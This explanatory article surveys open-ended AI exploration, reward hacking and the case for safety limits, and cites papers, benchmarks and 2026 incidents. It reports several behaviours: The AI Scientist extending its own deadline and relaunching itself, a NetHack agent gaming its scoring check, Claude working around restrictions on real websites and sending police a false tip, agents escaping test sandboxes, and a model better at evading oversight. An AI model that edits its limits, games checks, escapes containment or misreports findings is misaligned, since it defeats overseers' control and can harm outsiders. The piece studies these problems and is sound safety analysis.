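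The automated reviewer is not yet a good replacement for human reviewers. On papers from 2025, it was right about 66 per cent of the time, with accepted and rejected papers weighted equally. Human reviewers did equally well in an earlier experiment at another conference, but they made different mistakes. The automated reviewer accepted 52 per cent of the papers it should have rejected and rejected 17 per cent of those it should have accepted, while the human reviewers' error rates were the reverse, at 17 and 52 per cent.

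Suppose an agent writes 1,000 papers and 50 of them deserve to be accepted. At these rates, the automated reviewer would accept about 42 good papers and 494 bad ones, while human reviewers would accept 24 good papers and about 162 bad ones. An agent that can produce hundreds of papers a week needs an evaluator that reliably rejects bad ones.

### An agent that extended its own deadline

The 2024 version of The AI Scientist limited each experiment to two hours. When an experiment took too long, the agent sometimes edited the code to extend the limit, in one case to four hours, instead of making the experiment faster. In another run, its program kept starting new copies of itself until someone stopped it. In a third run, the agent saved the network after every training step and filled nearly a terabyte of storage.

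The agent's task was to complete an experiment, and changing a number was an easy way to do that, so these edits don't show that it wanted to escape control. The developers told Dharna's group that such attempts were easy to spot and fix, but wondered what a more capable agent might do.

The same freedom was also useful when the team forgot to create a results folder for the grokking experiments, and the agent fixed the mistake in its successful runs. Nobody had requested this change to the set-up or the longer deadline, but people could easily tell which one was welcome because they knew what the time limit was for.

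Lu and colleagues recommended running the agent in a strict sandbox, with limits on storage and internet access. A clock that the agent could not edit would have stopped the experiment after two hours, whatever the code contained.

### How an agent found the Oracle without looking for it

Extending a deadline breaks a rule, but a system can also defeat the purpose of a task while following every rule in its program. Dharna and colleagues describe two common causes of reward hacking. The score may reward the wrong thing, or a glitch in the environment may let a system earn the score without doing the work. Such flaws can be hard to notice in advance, as an agent that learned the computer game NetHack shows.

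In the 1987 video game NetHack, a player explores a randomly generated dungeon, finds an amulet at the bottom and returns to the surface. Winning is so rare that an agent rewarded only for a win would get no useful feedback. Researchers therefore often reward agents for scoring points instead. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the upper levels, killed monsters for points and made little progress towards the amulet.

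*Motif* (2023) uses a language model's judgments as a different source of reward. Martin Klissarov and colleagues used Llama 2, an openly available model, to compare pairs of messages from the game NetHack. It ranked a message about a staircase above "It's solid stone", for example, because a staircase might lead to progress. The researchers trained another model to turn these rankings into a numerical reward, and then trained an agent to earn it, so nobody had to list everything that counts as progress in the game.

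One test was to reach the Oracle, a character who lives between the fourth and ninth levels. The researchers considered this a good measure of skill because a player has to fight, manage supplies and find a route to get there. Earlier methods often failed. The new agent succeeded in 40 per cent of its attempts, a higher rate than any earlier method had achieved.

The researchers looked at the games and found that the agent was staying on the first level. It hunted for a monster called a yellow mold, killed it and ate it, which made the player hallucinate. During a hallucination, NetHack displays each monster as a random one that changes at every step. The scoring program checked only whether the Oracle's symbol was next to the player, so it recorded a success once a nearby monster was displayed as the Oracle.

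Suppose a monster was equally likely to appear as any of 400 kinds at each step. A single monster beside the agent would then have a 1 in 400 chance of looking like the Oracle at each step. If the agent stayed alive and kept a monster beside it for 1,000 steps, the chance of at least one match would be 1 − (399/400)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 92 per cent.

The scoring rule had seemed adequate because no earlier algorithm had found this trick. The researchers suspect that the language model's preferences helped their agent explore better and so reach rarer parts of the game. A better scoring program could check which monster was really there, but someone first had to discover that a monster's appearance could be false.

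### The argument of *AI Finds A Way*

Dharna and colleagues use the NetHack agent and their other cases to argue that reward hacking will not disappear as AI improves. The knowledge that language models learn from people can help a search find loopholes that a simpler program would never reach, even if it also helps the models avoid some absurd solutions. If another AI model judges the results, the search may exploit that model's mistakes too. Developers can correct each exploit they find, but this doesn't reliably prevent the next one.

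They don't want developers to eliminate surprise, since discoveries are surprising too. In science, researchers can distinguish discoveries from exploits by repeating experiments, checking proofs and asking experts to examine the results. For example, anyone could confirm the cap set FunSearch discovered by checking its points.

We can't estimate from the 26 cases how often reward hacking happens, because they are stories chosen for being surprising. Some were also easy to fix. But they show that a test that works for weak systems may stop working for stronger ones, which is a serious problem for developers who plan to reuse old safety tests on new models.

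### Why a fixed goal can hide the way to it

In their 2015 book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, the computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman argued that no score, however well designed, will be good enough if the goal is ambitious, because the intermediate discoveries, which they call stepping stones, often look nothing like the goal. Early electronic computers, for example, used vacuum tubes, which engineers had developed for radio and telephones. Someone in 1850 who funded only work that looked like progress towards a computer would probably have ignored the research that led to vacuum tubes.

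The same problem occurs on a small scale in a maze. Suppose a robot scores higher the closer it gets to the exit in a straight line, but a wall blocks the way and the only route starts in the opposite direction. A search that keeps the highest-scoring robots will end up with robots stuck at the wall. Lehman and Stanley's novelty search ignores the distance to the exit and keeps robots that end up somewhere new. Reaching the wall again gets no credit, so the search spreads through the rest of the maze and may find the exit.

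In a later experiment that Dharna and colleagues retell, Sumeet Batra and colleagues used a related method to find many ways for a simulated humanoid robot to walk. Such simulations usually end a trial when the robot's body drops too low, because a fallen robot seldom does anything useful. Without that rule, the robot fell over at once and learned to push itself along with its hips, while its feet hardly touched the ground. The researchers had assumed it could not move without using its feet, and the usual rule would have kept them from seeing that it could.

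But rewarding novelty can also go wrong. Peter Whidden trained an agent to play the video game Pokémon Red and rewarded it for seeing new screens. The agent soon left the first room, then stayed in one part of the starting town, where moving water, flowers and characters kept producing slightly different pictures. Even without a final goal, the agent was still being evaluated, and it exploited the evaluator's definition of "new". Whidden solved this by requiring a bigger difference before a picture counted as new.

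### A definition based on novelty and learning

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines open-endedness in a way that excludes this kind of endless trivial variation. An observer watches a system's products in sequence and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's average error in predicting product number T after seeing the first t products. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions.

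The products must be novel: for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).

They must also be learnable: whenever t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T).

There is always something later that is harder to predict, but seeing more of the past always improves the observer's predictions. For example, suppose the error in predicting aircraft design number T after seeing t designs is T − t. After 10 designs, the error is 2 for the twelfth design and 10 for the twentieth. After 15 designs, the error for the twentieth falls to 5.

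A television showing random static fails the test because, once the observer has learned the general pattern of static, later pictures are no harder to predict than earlier ones. If someone keeps switching the television to unrelated kinds of static, the pictures remain novel but aren't learnable, because earlier channels don't help the observer predict later ones.

Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a mouse, an engineering student and a superintelligent alien looking at the same series of new aircraft designs. The mouse cannot learn from the designs, and the alien may find nothing new in them, so the series is open-ended only for the student. A series can also stop being open-ended if the observer forgets things. For example, a reader who has forgotten what a derivative is will learn less from the next article on calculus.

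Under this definition, a machine would not be open-ended for people if nobody could follow its discoveries, however many it made. Alpöge's 17 million lines of uncommented code proved a theorem but did little to help most readers anticipate the next one. Hughes and colleagues also worry that a superhuman system with a better memory could keep learning from its own work after people had lost track. They say that, for safety, the observer who matters most should be human.

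They nevertheless think superhuman AI will need to be open-ended. A model can learn a great deal from a fixed collection of human text, but to go further it must form its own explanations and test them against evidence.

A system with a fixed goal can still be open-ended under this definition. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended because it kept producing strategies that professionals found surprising and could learn from, even though its only goal was to win. This weakens the case for abandoning fixed goals. Stanley and Lehman could reply that Go is unusual because an improving opponent makes the same goal harder step by step, while a distant goal such as curing a disease provides no similar series of steps.

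### The case for limits

Lehman and Clune have done much to promote open-ended exploration, but they also see its dangers. Their 2020 paper with Adrien Ecoffet, *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, describes a tension between creativity and control. Developers want results they could not have specified, but they also want to be sure the results will be safe. Tight limits can exclude valuable results along with harmful ones.

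Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, adopt the definition based on novelty and learning and use it to argue for caution. If a system will always go on to produce something less predictable, developers cannot list all the dangers in advance. A system that makes scientific discoveries might, for example, produce the recipe for a dangerous virus. Safety tests also go out of date as the system and its surroundings change, and agents that are harmless individually may do harm when they interact.

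Sheth and colleagues conclude that developers cannot maximize speed, novelty and safety at once. In drug discovery, they should accept slower work and less novelty, while a system that makes art or games can take more risks.

A defender of exploration can answer that people can often limit the harm a discovery can do without predicting the discovery. Nobody foresaw AlphaGo's 37th move, but it was certain to be a legal move on a Go board. The same reasoning supports free exploration inside a sandbox, with people checking each product before it leaves. The virus recipe is a harder case, because the information itself is dangerous and even the person who checks it could misuse it. The AI Scientist's deadline shows that a limit inside the sandbox is unreliable if the agent can edit it.

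Sheth and colleagues also argue that a fixed reward helps people predict what a system will do, because training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. But this can be of little help. The NetHack researchers knew the scoring rule and still did not expect the agent to eat a yellow mold, so people who want limits can't rely on fixed goals alone.

Yoshua Bengio and co-authors proposed a stronger restriction in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would explain observations and answer questions but have no goals of its own and take no actions in the world. It would consider several theories and attach probabilities to its answers. People could use it in research. It could also estimate the risk of another AI agent's proposed action, so people could block the action if the risk was too high.

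Despite its name, this system would be almost the opposite of The AI Scientist, which acts on its own ideas. Supporters of open-ended exploration can object that good explanations depend on experiments, and an AI that never acts must wait for people to supply evidence. Bengio's group can reply that people could run the experiments it suggests, as the antibiotic researchers did when they tested molecules their network had picked. Waiting for people would slow research, but it would also let them refuse a dangerous experiment. How much it would slow research depends partly on how much an AI system gains by choosing and running experiments itself.

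### How well current systems explore

Researchers at Fudan University, Tencent and Tsinghua University tested this in *ExplorationBench* (2026), which puts AI systems in small artificial worlds with misleading instruction manuals. One world is a programming language with 31 rules to discover. One hidden rule combines each whole number in a program with 27 by comparing their binary digits, so an instruction to print 100 prints 127.

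Each system reads the manual and a few worked examples, then has four rounds to write test programs and see what they do. Afterwards it has to solve 70 new tasks without running any code, and a program checks the answers exactly. Memorised knowledge of ordinary programming helps little because the hidden rules contradict it.

In its best attempt, Claude Opus 5 scored 3.8 per cent before exploring and 89.0 per cent afterwards, the highest score among ten systems. When systems had the same number of turns but no feedback from the artificial world, they scored between 0.5 and 11.0 per cent, so systems clearly learned from their experiments when they did get feedback.

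But the results varied widely. Kimi K3 scored 79.0 per cent in one attempt and 5.7 per cent in another under the same conditions. Systems also had trouble using what they had found. They solved only 73.4 per cent of the tasks for which they had correctly stated every required rule.

The researchers then replayed the experiments from each system's best attempt without letting the system choose them, and nine of the ten systems did worse. This is limited evidence for letting AI choose its own experiments, because it compares the best of three free attempts with a single replay. Systems may also interpret the same results differently each time, so a single replay could easily fall short of the best attempt even if choosing the experiments made no difference.

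In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) went further and gave 12 AI models no question to answer, only an instruction to explore a simulated room with balls and boxes. In 14 of the 15 scenes, one law of physics differed from the real one.

In one scene, a hidden force drove a red ball north, but pushing or throwing any movable object briefly switched the force off. When the ball started moving again, GPT-6-Astra postponed a planned test to find out why, measured the delay and worked out the rule. Gemini 3.7 Flash observed a similar restart but continued with its original plan.

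A discovery counted only if the model described the law correctly and its experiments supported all its claims. GPT-6-Astra met both conditions in 16.7 per cent of its runs, and the other 11 models never did. Claude Opus 5 also identified the altered law in 16.7 per cent of its runs, but none of its reports passed the check on evidence. The judge was another OpenAI model, so the comparison is worth repeating with a different judge.

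When the researchers told GPT-6-Astra to look for altered laws and gave it a clue about each scene, its successes rose from 7 in 42 runs to 12 in 42 (28.6 per cent), though the improvement could be chance. Raising the limit from 100 turns to 500 did not help. The model still stopped after about 40, sometimes with questions unanswered.

Models also reported laws that didn't exist. In the scene with ordinary physics, 36.1 per cent of reports contained false or unsupported claims. One model concluded that a grey tile had less friction because a ball travelled farther on it, but the ball was already moving before the push.

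The two tests differ too much to compare their scores directly. But together they suggest that current systems can learn a great deal by experiment when they know what they are looking for, and are much less reliable at noticing what needs an explanation. For now, this favours letting people choose the question and giving the AI system some freedom over the experiments.

### Unintended actions on real websites

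An agent with internet access can affect people who don't know that an experiment is taking place. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some that belonged to US government agencies. Most often, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

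In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip through a website about unsolved murders. Fortune reported in October 2026 that the tip was marked as spam, but the police objected that the company took two months to detect and report it.

Testing usually lets people find a fault before it affects anyone else, but here the tests themselves caused the problem. Cutting off an agent's internet access protects outsiders but makes the tests less like real use, so developers may learn less about how the agent will behave after release. They could build realistic copies of websites inside a sandbox, but a model that recognises the copies may behave differently on real sites. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026, reported that the model was better at evading oversight in some tests.

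Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed more serious incidents, in which AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that the European Commission had asked both companies how they test and contain their models. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as early as that month.

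Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has allowed the Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Some lawyers argue that an exemption for research covers the tests in which these incidents happened. But the exemption, adopted in 2024, does not extend to testing in real-world conditions. The Commission may therefore have to decide whether a test that began in a sandbox became a real-world test when the agent got out.
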